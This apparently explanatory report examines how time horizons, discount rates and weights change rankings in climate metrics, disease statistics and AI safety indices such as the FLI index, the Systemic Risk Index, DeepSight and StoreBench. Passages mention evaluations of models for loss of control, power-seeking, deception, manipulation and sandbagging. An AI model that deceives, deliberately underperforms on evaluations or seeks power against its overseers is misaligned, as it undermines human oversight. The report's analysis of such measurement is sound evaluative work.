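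With a moving horizon, the ranking of two plans can also reverse as time passes. Suppose a company can postpone a disaster from year 19 to year 21, but at double the damage. With a 20-year horizon, postponing looks like a pure gain today because year 21 is not counted. A year later, both dates are inside the horizon and postponing looks twice as bad as the alternative. A constant discount rate avoids this, because the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as time passes. In the survey *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Greaves notes that people generally take this kind of inconsistency as a sign of irrationality.

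### Reasons to discount

The standard economic reason for discounting is growth. If later generations are richer, losing a given amount of money will hurt them less. Economists usually express this with the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + η · g

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who is twice as rich. The term δ is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which well-being itself counts for less with each year of delay.

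The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus reached very different conclusions about how much to spend on limiting climate change, and Greaves traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates. Stern's rate is 1.4% a year (0.1 + 1 × 1.3) and Nordhaus's is 5% (1 + 2 × 2). Damage 100 years away counts for 25% of its size at Stern's rate and 0.8% at Nordhaus's.

Growth is a weak reason to discount the worst AI harms. It justifies discounting lost consumption, but a death is just as great a loss when other people are richer. If a catastrophe made later generations poorer, g would be negative, and the equation would give their losses more weight. Greaves also points out that the standard framework is built for small changes to the future, and losing control of civilisation would be a large one.

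Uncertainty is another common reason, since a harm forecast for the distant future may never happen. But an analyst who has already multiplied each harm by its probability, or applied Tarsney's yearly chance of cancellation, counts the same doubt twice by also discounting for it. Uncertainty about the right discount rate gives distant harms more weight, because the lowest rate dominates a long-run average, as it did with cancellation rates. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be correct, the average weight of a harm in year 100 is 19%, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7% rather than 3%, the average of the two rates. Britain and France use discount rates that decline over time.

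Humanity might also die out from some other cause first, leaving no one to be harmed. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts on discounting in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, and respondents gave this reason for a positive δ more often than any other. One economist suggested about 0.2% a year for catastrophic risk, which leaves a harm in year 100 with 82% of its weight. So this reason supports some discounting, but far less than 12.6%.

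Compilers of an AI index can reasonably discount later harms by the chance that a pandemic or an asteroid ends humanity first. But if they included the chance that AI does so, a model that made extinction more likely would raise the discount rate, which would make its other long-term harms seem smaller.

### Whether later people count for less

The central ethical dispute is about δ, because growth and extinction risk are reasons to discount that don't depend on treating anyone's well-being as less important. Greaves gives three arguments for setting δ to zero:

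- *Impartiality.* Curing a headache is equally valuable in any year, if the person and the circumstances are the same.
- *The Pareto principle.* If Sarah could live in this century or the next, would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected, then the later life is surely the better outcome. A positive δ can make it the worse one.
- *Past deaths.* If the same rate applies to the past, earlier deaths were worse than present ones. At 3.3% a year, one death a century ago would count as much as 26 today. If the rate applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret decisions they are about to make.

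Defenders of a positive δ reply that morality allows people to favour those close to them. Most of us think parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and the present generation might likewise favour itself. The usual answer is that this confuses what is valuable with what people must do. Someone can accept that a stranger's life is worth as much as their own child's without having to treat the two equally, so an index that measures harm need not include the preference.

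A stronger argument for discounting is that impartiality between generations requires too much sacrifice. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, δ = 0 would mean people had to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway. Some economists respond by choosing a higher η, which lowers the value of giving to richer people. Others expect technical progress to reduce the savings needed.

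Without a horizon or a discount rate, any harm that continues forever has an infinite total, so an index would give the same score to a permanent loss of one dollar a year and a permanent dictatorship. Compilers who include permanent harms therefore need some way to limit the total, but that need isn't a reason to think later people matter less.

Experts still disagree about discounting. *Government discounting controversies*, a working paper, rejects the arguments for a zero or near-zero δ. By contrast, *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change* recommends that climate policy abandon the discount rate altogether, because the rate represents the underlying concerns poorly.

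Yet people who disagree about δ can agree on an overall rate. Nesje and colleagues compared the views of 29 philosophers and 197 economists on discounting over horizons of at least 100 years. The median δ was 0% among philosophers and 0.5% among economists. But 77% of the economists, and all but one of the philosophers who gave a range, were comfortable recommending an overall rate of 2%. Only one philosopher and fewer than a fifth of the economists would have accepted a rate above 5%. The philosophers' figures are less reliable, because only 15 of them answered any of the numerical questions.

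Even with this much agreement, the ranking of models A and B would still depend on the discount rate. At 2% a year, B is more harmful, with a total of 50 against A's 45. At 3%, A is more harmful, with 43 against 33.

### Three sets of weights in ReCiPe

The same choice has already arisen for some composite measures in other fields. Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. *ReCiPe 2016 v1.1* (Huijbregts, Steinmann and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used method for this, with three complete sets of weights, one for each of three outlooks on the future. The individualist outlook is based on short-term interests and well-established effects, the hierarchist one is based on scientific consensus, and the egalitarian one is the most cautious.

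The last column of the next table, calculated from ReCiPe's health factors, shows how many kilograms of carbon dioxide do as much damage to human health as one kilogram of fine particles.

| Outlook | Climate horizon | Methane's weight | Carbon dioxide equal to 1 kg of particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 20 years | 84 | 7,800 kg |
| Hierarchist | 100 years | 34 | 680 kg |
| Egalitarian | 1,000 years | 4.8 | 48 kg |

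The health damage per kilogram of particles is the same in all three sets, while the damage per kilogram of carbon dioxide rises about 160-fold from the first to the last. Only part of this increase comes from the horizon, because the outlooks also differ in their assumptions about how well people will adapt and how society will develop. Between the first two, carbon dioxide's health damage rises about elevenfold, while its summed forcing grows only 3.7-fold over the same horizons. The other assumptions and the delay between forcing and warming account for the remaining factor of about three. Methane's weight of 34 also includes a climate feedback that the other two sets leave out. A user who switches outlooks therefore can't tell how much of the change in a score is due to time.

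*The influence of value choices in life cycle impact assessment* (De Schryver, Humbert and Huijbregts, 2012) tested how much such choices affect results. It scored the health damage from 756 products using an earlier set of weights based on the same three outlooks. That set used horizons of 20 years, 100 years and infinity, and discount rates of 5%, 3% and 0%.

The egalitarian scores were on average 280 times the individualist ones. Because the ratio varied between products, some pairs changed places in the rankings. For example, corrugated kraftliner board, a packaging material, ranks as more harmful than chipboard under the individualist outlook because producing it releases more particles. Under the egalitarian outlook, chipboard ranks as more harmful because its carbon dioxide emissions are higher.

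De Schryver and colleagues estimate that if two products' scores differ by more than a factor of 30, one can be 95% confident that the choice of outlook won't change their order. For 75% confidence, a factor of 7 is enough. These margins are wider than the fivefold limit for moving from 20 to 100 years, because the outlooks also differ in their discount rates and in which health effects they include.

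*ReCiPe2016* (Huijbregts, Steinmann and colleagues, 2016), the journal article that presents the ReCiPe method, encourages users to run all three sets instead of settling on one outlook, and to see whether their conclusions hold.

### Why disease statistics stopped discounting

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how many years of healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. It originally discounted future health at 3% a year. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues, 2006) gives the main justification for this, which resembles Arrow's argument about savings. Eradicating a disease benefits every later generation, so without discounting, the whole health budget would go to eradication and research, leaving nothing for people who are ill now.

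Discounting makes the deaths of children count for less relative to those of older people. At this rate, a death that takes away 80 years of life counts as about 30 years, and one that takes away 15 counts as about 12. The child's death then counts for two and a half times as much as the older person's, down from more than five times. Without discounting, diseases that mainly affect children, such as malaria and measles, gained importance relative to heart disease and stroke in the 2006 analysis. But the overall ranking of causes didn't change much, because the causes differed so widely in how many people they affected.

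In *Quantifying the burden of disease due to premature mortality in Hong Kong*, Plass, Chau and colleagues (2013) found that 3% discounting reduced the total years of life lost by 25.5%, and the years lost to injuries by 39.8%. The major changes they report in the ranking of causes came from a different adjustment, which gave extra weight to years lived as a young adult. With that adjustment and no discounting, self-inflicted injuries moved from fifth place to third.

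The 2010 edition of the global study dropped both adjustments. IHME, which runs the study, attributes the change to criticism and to advice from philosophers, ethicists and economists, while *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* says the aim was to make the figures simpler to calculate and interpret. Many other researchers now omit both adjustments, as did 77% of the studies reviewed in *Burden of infectious disease studies in Europe and the United Kingdom*.

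Dropping the discount rate was easier for disease statistics than it would be for an AI index. Each death accounts for a limited number of lost years of life, so the total stays finite without discounting or a horizon. An AI index that counted only deaths and injuries could also do without both, but one that included permanent loss of control would still need a cutoff, a discount rate or an estimate of when the harm might end.

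## Whether published AI rankings change with the horizon or the weights

None of the published AI rankings discussed below has a stated time horizon for adding up harm. They are based on grades for companies' safety practices, tests of how models respond to dangerous requests, measurements of what models can do, or surveys of how worried experts are. So nobody can recalculate these rankings for 20 and 100 years to see whether the order changes.

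Most published AI rankings use weights, and anyone can recalculate the rankings with different ones. Doing so shows which pairs of companies or models are close enough to swap places, and how large a change in weight that would take. A time horizon could affect these rankings only by changing the same weights.

### AI's adverse outcomes: 30th, 5th and 8th

Of the published rankings, the survey ranking in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) looks most like methane's 20-year and 100-year values. It places "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th of 33 global risks over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

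In August and September 2025, the World Economic Forum asked its network of academics, executives, officials and others to rate the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity meant the effect on people, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. The Forum ranked the risks by average rating, using answers from 1,105 people who had rated at least one.

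Over two years, geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons) ranks first and AI ranks far below it. Over ten years, AI ranks 5th and geoeconomic confrontation ranks 19th. Their order reverses, as it does for the gas car and the petrol car, but probably for a different reason.

Two and ten years are forecast horizons here, and the respondents don't seem to have added up harm over them. A running total of harm can't be smaller after ten years than after two, yet geoeconomic confrontation, alone among the 33 risks, was rated less severe on average over ten years than over two. Respondents were apparently judging how bad each problem would be during the period or towards its end. AI overtook other risks because people expect the world to change, whereas the two cars swapped places although neither car's emissions changed.

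The survey also has no data on individual models, because it treats AI as a single entry. If the experts are right, the whole industry becomes a bigger worry, but the ranking of models within it is still unknown.

AI's jump of 25 places is an imprecise measure even of worry, because when many risks have similar average scores, a modest increase can move one past many others. According to the World Economic Forum, biodiversity loss had the largest increase in severity score and climbed 24 places, from 26th to 2nd. AI's score increased less, but it climbed 25 places.

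AI's low two-year rank may partly reflect how the Forum divided the list. Misinformation ranks 2nd over two years and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI contributes to both. Someone worried about deepfakes could have recorded that worry under misinformation. The Forum itself suggests this explanation, along with the simpler one that respondents see AI's own risks as still distant.

The report contains a third rank for AI, 8th place for 2026, but it comes from a different question than the other two. For 2026, each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and the Forum counted the picks. AI got 4% of them, or about 50 out of 1,302. The three ranks together therefore don't show that concern about AI drops sharply after 2026 and then recovers.

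A small, very worried group can give a risk a high rank in a count like this while hardly changing its average severity rating. Suppose 96 of 100 people rate AI's severity at 3 and the other four rate it at 7. The average is only 3.16, but AI gets its 4% if all four pick it as the top risk.

### Current harms and existential safety in the FLI index

The best-known ranking of AI companies by safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and gave each a letter grade in up to six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI converted the grades to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3),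 averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

Each domain therefore has a weight of about 17%. Within a domain, FLI set no fixed weights and let each expert decide how much each piece of evidence should count. It also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can reweight the domains but not the evidence within them.

Two of the domains can roughly stand in for near and distant harm. Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, recorded incidents and military use. Existential Safety covers plans, monitoring and research for keeping very capable future systems under control. If the index had a time horizon, a short one would presumably give more weight to Current Harms and a long one to Existential Safety.

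The match is poor in several ways. Existential Safety grades a company's preparation, not an amount of harm, and the catastrophe the company is preparing for could happen within 20 years. Some current harms last much longer. FLI's reviewers discuss lawsuits over suicides by chatbot users, and a person who dies young loses decades of life. FLI also warns that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates current harm, because effects such as the concentration of power are hard to measure or attribute to one company.

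The next table shows the published totals and the two grades. The last two columns are new averages calculated from the letter grades in all six domains.

| Company | Published total | Current Harms | Existential Safety | From letters, equal weights | From letters, half on Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 2.10 | 2.06 |
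| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 1.95 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | F | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 | 0.07 |

No company is graded above another in one domain and below it in the other. Of the 36 pairs among the nine companies, 19 have the same company ahead in both domains, and the other 17 are tied in at least one.

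The same is true of the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered eight companies. The top three all got a D for Existential Safety and the other five all got an F. The top three also all scored higher than the other five on Current Harms.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many companies failed. An F covers every score from 0 up to 0.7, so the six companies with an F in summer 2026 could still have different scores. Meta may well be ahead of Z.ai within that range, because FLI's reviewers noted approvingly that Meta has started to engage with frontier risks and found little evidence that Z.ai has. If Meta is ahead, the two domains rank this pair in opposite orders. But Meta's lead on Existential Safety would be less than 0.7 points, while Z.ai leads by more than 0.7 on Current Harms. In an index of just these two domains, Existential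 Safety would need over half the weight before Meta could rank ahead.

### How much weight would move Meta

In the full index, Meta is fourth and Z.ai fifth. Meta's advantage comes from the domains other than Current Harms, so more weight on Current Harms should eventually put Z.ai ahead. Let w be that weight, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. Meta has 0.7 on Current Harms and an average of 1.12 on the other five. Z.ai has 1.7 and 0.34. The two companies tie when

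0.7w + 1.12(1 − w) = 1.7w + 0.34(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or about 44%. The same calculation puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Meta at 39%, and DeepSeek ahead of xAI at 36%.

These figures are approximate because a letter gives only the lower end of a range. A C- could be anything from 1.7 up to 2.0, which is also why averages calculated from letters are lower than the published totals. If we use the published totals to fix the sum of each company's six scores, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each overtake Meta somewhere between 38% and 49%, but we can't tell which would do so first. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades equal or beat Z.ai's in every domain, yet its published total is 0.01 lower, so the decimals hidden by the letters can be enough to decide the order.

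A change of horizon could shift the weights this much. At 44%, Current Harms counts about 3.9 times as much as each other domain, which is within the fivefold limit for a switch between 20 and 100 years, provided the harms never grow. Suppose FLI's equal weights are right for 100 years, current harms are all brief, and the harms the other five domains guard against are all permanent. A 20-year horizon would then raise Current Harms to half of the total weight, and Meta would drop from fourth place to sixth, as the table's last column shows.

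Those assumptions are extreme, and nothing in the index supports them, but they show that a horizon could reverse these pairs. Giving more weight to Existential Safety, as a longer horizon might, does not change the order by letter grade, because the top three already lead and the rest all score zero on it.

The top three also rank above the other six under any weights, because each has a higher grade than each of the six in every domain. On the letter grades, one company dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs. The five exceptions are Meta paired with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and xAI paired with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

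Anthropic's first place is almost as secure. Its letter grades match or exceed OpenAI's in every domain. Both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, where FLI says OpenAI leads, so that lead must be under 0.4 points. OpenAI could come first only if Risk Assessment made up more than about 57% of the index.

Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, without any reweighting. Some of this presumably reflects what the companies did, but not all of it does, because FLI also added two indicators to Current Harms, on incidents and military use, and changed part of its panel.

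### The Systemic Risk Index and its settings

The Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard of model tests by Emmerson and colleagues, is more useful for this kind of exercise because users can change its settings. It has no time component. It scores models from 0 to 100 on how safely they respond in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

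Emmerson and colleagues altered 1,188 items from published benchmarks because a model may have been trained on the originals. Each item appears in four altered forms, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up request to reconsider, and once inside an invented workplace scenario with documents and pressure to finish a task. The average setting combines the scores from all these conditions. The worst-case setting averages a model's lowest scores, one per item.

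Two OpenAI models swap order when only the setting changes. With the average setting, GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of GPT-oss-120b by 83.70 to 83.52. With the worst-case setting, it is behind by 65.35 to 65.94.

The 18 models make 153 pairs, and switching from the average to the worst case reverses five of them.

| Ahead on average | Behind on average | Average scores | Worst-case scores |
|---|---|---|---|
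| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-oss-120b | 83.70, 83.52 | 65.35, 65.94 |
| GLM 5 | Grok 4.3 | 82.91, 81.31 | 61.42, 61.89 |
| GLM 5.2 | Grok 4.5 | 79.72, 77.41 | 57.95, 59.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B | 72.42, 72.35 | 35.83, 50.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.42, 72.31 | 35.83, 49.28 |

The first three reversals are between models that score within about two points of each other both on average and in the worst case, and the grading isn't precise enough to separate them reliably. When a person checked a sample of the altered items, 17% no longer tested the same harm as the original. The last two reversals matter more because Llama 3.1 is level with Gemma and Qwen on average but more than 13 points behind both in the worst case, so it must fail badly on at least one version of many items.

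The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-oss-120b also depends on how the test conditions are weighted. The published average gives half the weight to the workplace scenarios and half to the four altered forms together. Sol scores 88.10 on the scenarios and 79.29 on the altered forms, while GPT-oss-120b scores 83.68 and 83.36. Sol would lose its lead if the scenarios counted for less than 48%. If all five conditions counted equally, the scenarios would get 20%, and GPT-oss-120b would lead by more than two points.

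### Cyberattacks against loss of control

The index's four areas allow another rough test of near and distant harm, this time with scores that don't cluster at zero. Cyberattacks can serve as the near harm and loss of control as the distant one. The next table gives worst-case scores for four providers, with each score combining the results of that provider's models.

| Provider | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Equal-weight average |
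|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Meta | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 |

Here, four of the 36 pairs of providers rank in opposite orders on cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI is safer than Z.ai on cyberattacks but less safe on loss of control, and the same is true of Meta compared with DeepSeek. The other two pairs are OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI and Z.ai.

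A small increase in the weight on loss of control reverses the first pair. Z.ai passes xAI once loss of control gets more than 29% of the weight instead of 25%, with the other three areas sharing the rest equally. DeepSeek passes Meta at 45%. Loss of control would have to count 1.25 times as much as each of the other areas in the first case and 2.4 times as much in the second. Both ratios are well below the factor of five that switching from 20 to 100 years could produce if loss of control were permanent and the other harms brief.

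These results are stronger than the FLI ones in one respect, because the scores are numbers rather than broad grades. But the loss-of-control score comes entirely from one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions on topics such as whether the model wants power, resources or survival. A model's answers to such questions are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of it in 2060. xAI and Z.ai are also nearly tied under the original weights, with a gap of only 0.3 points.

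### A weight for capability

The dashboard has a second control, a slider for how much a model's capability should count against it. A model that would help with an attack is more dangerous if it is also good at planning one. Emmerson and colleagues combine the two with the formula

score(w) = s^(1−w) · (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score and c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only safety counts. At 1, only capability counts, and the least capable model ranks best.

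This is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the components together, whereas the FLI index adds them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the condition for a swap then has the same form as the one for fuels. Suppose model 1 is safer than model 2 but also more capable. They tie when

(1 − w) · ln(s₁ ÷ s₂) = w · ln((100 − c₂) ÷ (100 − c₁))

If we call the first logarithm A and the second B, the weight at which they swap is

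w = A ÷ (A + B)

A is model 1's advantage in safety and B is its disadvantage in capability, both measured as ratios. Model 1 ranks as safer below this weight, and model 2 ranks as safer above it.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had a capability score of 50 and GPT-oss-120b had one of 30. With their average safety scores, A is 0.002 and B is 0.34, so the two models would swap ranks at a weight of 0.6%. If their safety scores were instead 87.85 and 72.35, the actual averages of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 31B, they would swap at 37%.

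An extra point of capability lowers the second factor by 2% if c is 50, but by 5% if c is 80. At a fixed weight, the slider therefore affects the order of two very capable models more than that of two weaker ones with the same capability gap.

A more capable model could do damage on a larger scale and for longer, but the capability slider is not measured in years, so users cannot tell which setting would correspond to a horizon of 20 years or 100.

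### First place and the weight of one test

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on nine severe risks, including deception, dangerous knowledge and manipulation, and averaged the nine scores with equal weight. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first with 74.93 out of 100, but its manipulation score of 1.11 was the joint lowest. GPT-4o came second overall with 73.64 and had the highest manipulation score, 33.33.

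The nine tests are weighted equally, at 11.1% each. GPT-4o would take first place if manipulation's weight rose to 14.5% and the other eight tests shared the rest equally. Manipulation would then count 36% more than each other test, a far smaller change than the threefold difference in methane's weight between the 20-year and 100-year horizons.

The follow-ups on chatbot persuasion cover months, not decades, so they can't settle whether a longer horizon would raise or lower this weight.

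Some pairs of models keep their order under any, or almost any, weights, although Zhang and colleagues stress that no model leads on more than two of the nine tests. GPT-4o scores at least as well as Gemma-3-27B on all nine, so no weights can put Gemma ahead. GPT-4o trails Mistral-Small-24B on only one test, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation), by 0.09 points. Mistral's model would overtake it only if sandbagging made up about 98% of the index. As with the high-pressure ship engine and fuel oil, one falls just short of dominating the other, but the ranking is secure in practice.

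### Capability indices and a simulated shop

Many AI rankings measure only what models can do on the date of the test. A 20-year or 100-year total has no meaning for these rankings until somebody estimates the harm that those abilities will later cause.

Capability rankings do show how often changing the weights changes models' ranks. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven models run a simulated online clothes shop. The total score is 70% business results (mainly how much the shop's net assets grow), 20% reliability in shipping orders and handling returns, and 10% for continuing to work until the end. They also tried two other sets of weights, one with 50% on business and 40% on reliability, and one with business alone.

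Only one of the 21 pairs changed order. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the original weights (0.552 to 0.538), but lower when reliability has a weight of 40% (0.608 to 0.619). If the weight for staying at work remains at 10%, their order changes when the weight for reliability reaches about 31%.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues describe the ranking as essentially stable, and the component scores explain why. All seven models got full marks for staying at work, and in every pair except Gemini and Sol, the model with the better business score also has the better reliability score. One model therefore dominates the other in 20 of the 21 pairs, so no choice of weights would have produced a reversal beyond Gemini and Sol. A weight test is informative only about pairs without dominance, and counting those first would save some effort.

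StoreBench also comes closest to a ranking over two lengths of time. Its main tasks last 30 to 45 simulated days, and a separate one lasts a year. The business score counts the money the shop earns up to the last day and ignores what happens afterwards. A time horizon in a safety index sets a similar cutoff, but for harm instead of money.

| Model | Short tasks | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 |
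| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 |

Five of the 21 pairs have a different order in the year-long task, compared with one when the weights changed. This doesn't establish that duration matters more than weights, because Raghuvanshi and colleagues also changed other parts of the year-long task. They used different software to connect the models to the shop, gave the models more room for reasoning and left out scripted shocks such as a failing supplier. They say they can't isolate the effect of the software.

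Two of the five reversals involve Qwen and the two Claude models, which all scored within 0.008 of one another over the year. The other three involve Gemini, GPT and Muse. In four of its nine year-long attempts, Gemini waited for a background program to run the shop when the program was not doing so, and averaged about 0.1. In the other five it averaged 0.799, slightly above GPT's overall figure. A longer test gives such a failure more time to do damage, so test length affects how well the models perform, whereas a time horizon changes only how much of a fixed performance is counted.

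### Forty-seven versions of one ranking

The most thorough test of weights among these rankings is in *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 135 countries by how well they govern AI. The index gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 10% to the involvement of civil society groups, and 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law and data protection.

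A statistical audit then recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. It tried different methods of putting the indicators on a common scale, used original, equal or random weights, and combined the three parts by adding or multiplying. A few variants used only the order of the countries on each indicator and ignored the sizes of the gaps between them.

Across the variants that keep a simple linear scale, about a third of the countries moved by no more than five places and about two-thirds by no more than ten. Norway stayed first and South Sudan last in the narrower set of variants that the compilers use for reporting. In the middle of the ranking, China is published as 42nd but ranges from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is published as 77th but ranges from 48th to 79th.

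Countries in the middle of a ranking move more for the same reason that Meta and Z.ai can swap places but Anthropic and Mistral can't. Countries at the top tend to score well on most measures and those at the bottom poorly, so a top country often beats a bottom one on every measure, and changing the weights can't reverse their order.

Changing the common scale changed countries' ranks least, and changing the weights changed them more. Equal weights had a particularly large effect because they raise the share of civil society involvement from 10% to 33%. Multiplying the parts instead of adding them had the largest effect, because high scores on other parts can no longer fully make up for a very low score on one.

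The choice between adding and multiplying scores also arises in a safety index. FLI adds its domain scores, so a company can offset an F for Existential Safety with good whistleblowing rules. If FLI multiplied them instead, a zero in any domain would give a company a total of zero. Going by the letter grades, six of the nine companies would then tie for last place.

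## Stating the horizon when an index is published

Today's AI rankings don't need a time horizon, because none of them adds up harm over time. Climate negotiators have had to choose one, and they have argued about the choice since the 1990s. Their rules, and New York State's 2026 dispute over its own rule, suggest what the publisher of an AI index with a horizon should tell readers.

### One horizon for every country

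All countries have to use the same time horizon in their greenhouse-gas reports, rather than choosing and stating their own. The current rule under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) is decision 7/CP.27, *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, which countries adopted in November 2022. It requires GWP-100 values from one table in the IPCC's 2013 assessment, and countries had to start using them by the end of 2024. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules have required 100-year values since 2018.

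A country may also publish totals based on other metrics, such as GTP, as supplementary information. It must then give the values it used and name the IPCC report they came from. The countries' technical committee will discuss the subject again in 2027, and countries must consider by 2028 whether the standard values need updating.

According to *Common metrics*, the UNFCCC's history of the rule, countries first agreed in 1995 that they could add a second horizon to the 100-year one. A year later they settled on 100 years for any use of GWPs.

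The rule has to name an IPCC table as well as a number of years, because the IPCC revises its values. *Metrics for methane emissions* (Moosmann and Herold, 2023) lists the 100-year values for methane that successive UN rules have prescribed, which were 21, then 25, then 28. Two totals with the same horizon can therefore use methane values that differ by as much as a third.

The 100-year horizon is a convention. Howarth and Jacobson (2026), in *The scientific importance of GWP20 as a policy and communication tool*, defend a 20-year horizon with a quotation from the IPCC's 2013 assessment: "there is no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices". The quotation gives no more support to 20 years than to 100. The IPCC also concluded there that the best metric and horizon depend on which aspects of climate change matter most for the purpose at hand.

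At a meeting summarised in UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), IPCC experts gave reasons for keeping GWP-100. Most of the research literature uses it, and it roughly matches the relative damage from methane at common discount rates. Policies based on it also come within a few per cent of the lowest cost of limiting warming to 2°C, though the experts acknowledged that this match is accidental.

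### New York's switch from 20 years to 100

New York's climate law of 2019 used a 20-year horizon. It also counted out-of-state emissions from producing and transporting the fuels New Yorkers burned. Howarth and Jacobson explain that the state had banned the fracking of shale gas but still imported most of its gas from shale fields in Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Lawmakers wanted to take responsibility for the methane that leaked along the way.

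In early 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul argued that New York would be "almost number one" in the nation if it could use a 100-year horizon. *Climate Disruption, Energy Affordability, and Greenhouse-Gas Accounting in New York* (Howarth, 2026) calls that claim simply wrong. Nobody could check it by comparing the published totals, because New York uses 20 years and nearly all other states use 100. A fair ranking needs every state on the same horizon. Similarly, if AI companies each chose and stated their own horizon, readers would know what every figure meant but couldn't use the figures to rank the companies.

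Sixty-seven scientists and engineers asked Hochul to keep the 20-year horizon, while Hausfather argued publicly for dropping it. Hochul signed the change into law on 26 May 2026. The legal definition of carbon dioxide equivalent now refers to 100 years instead of 20 (BCLP, *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, 2026).

Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) compares New York's old method with the UN's, which is close to the new state method but not identical. For the same 2023 emissions, the old method gives 354 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 14.8% below 1990, and the UN method gives 191 million tonnes, 24% below 1990.

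The horizon accounts for only part of that gap, because the amendment also stopped counting emissions from producing and transporting imported fuels. Columbia Law School considers this second change more important for how natural gas compares with other fuels. Changing the horizon alone can still make a large difference. *Emission Equivalence Metrics* (DeLessio, 2026) gives the example of a dairy farm whose total falls from 15,600 tonnes to 7,200.

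New York kept its target of an 85% cut by 2050 but changed the metric behind the percentage. A tonne of methane now counts for about a third as much towards the target, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide, as it did before. An IPCC expert at the 2023 workshop had warned that a government can unintentionally change the climate outcome if it changes the metric and keeps the same numerical target.

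People on both sides expected practical consequences. S&P Global reported that gas industry panellists thought the longer horizon would benefit them. State senator Peter Harckham told Tullis and Hughes (2026), in *Budget adds funds for environmental work, along with climate law delay*, that the new way of counting methane weakens the push to close polluting power plants, which harm nearby residents' health. While the proposal was still being negotiated, the Center on Global Energy Policy had warned in *New York's Climate Law* that both sides were focused on how the change would affect the state's scorecard rather than on how to compare the damage from the two gases.

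Compilers of an AI index could choose the horizon before calculating any scores, so that nobody could accuse them of picking it for its results. If they later changed the horizon, they could publish one edition under both the old and new methods and change nothing else, so that readers could see the effect of the horizon alone. New Yorkers could see that their horizon had changed, because it was written into the law, but they couldn't tell from the headline totals how much difference that change made on its own.

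### Two numbers, separate totals or one standard

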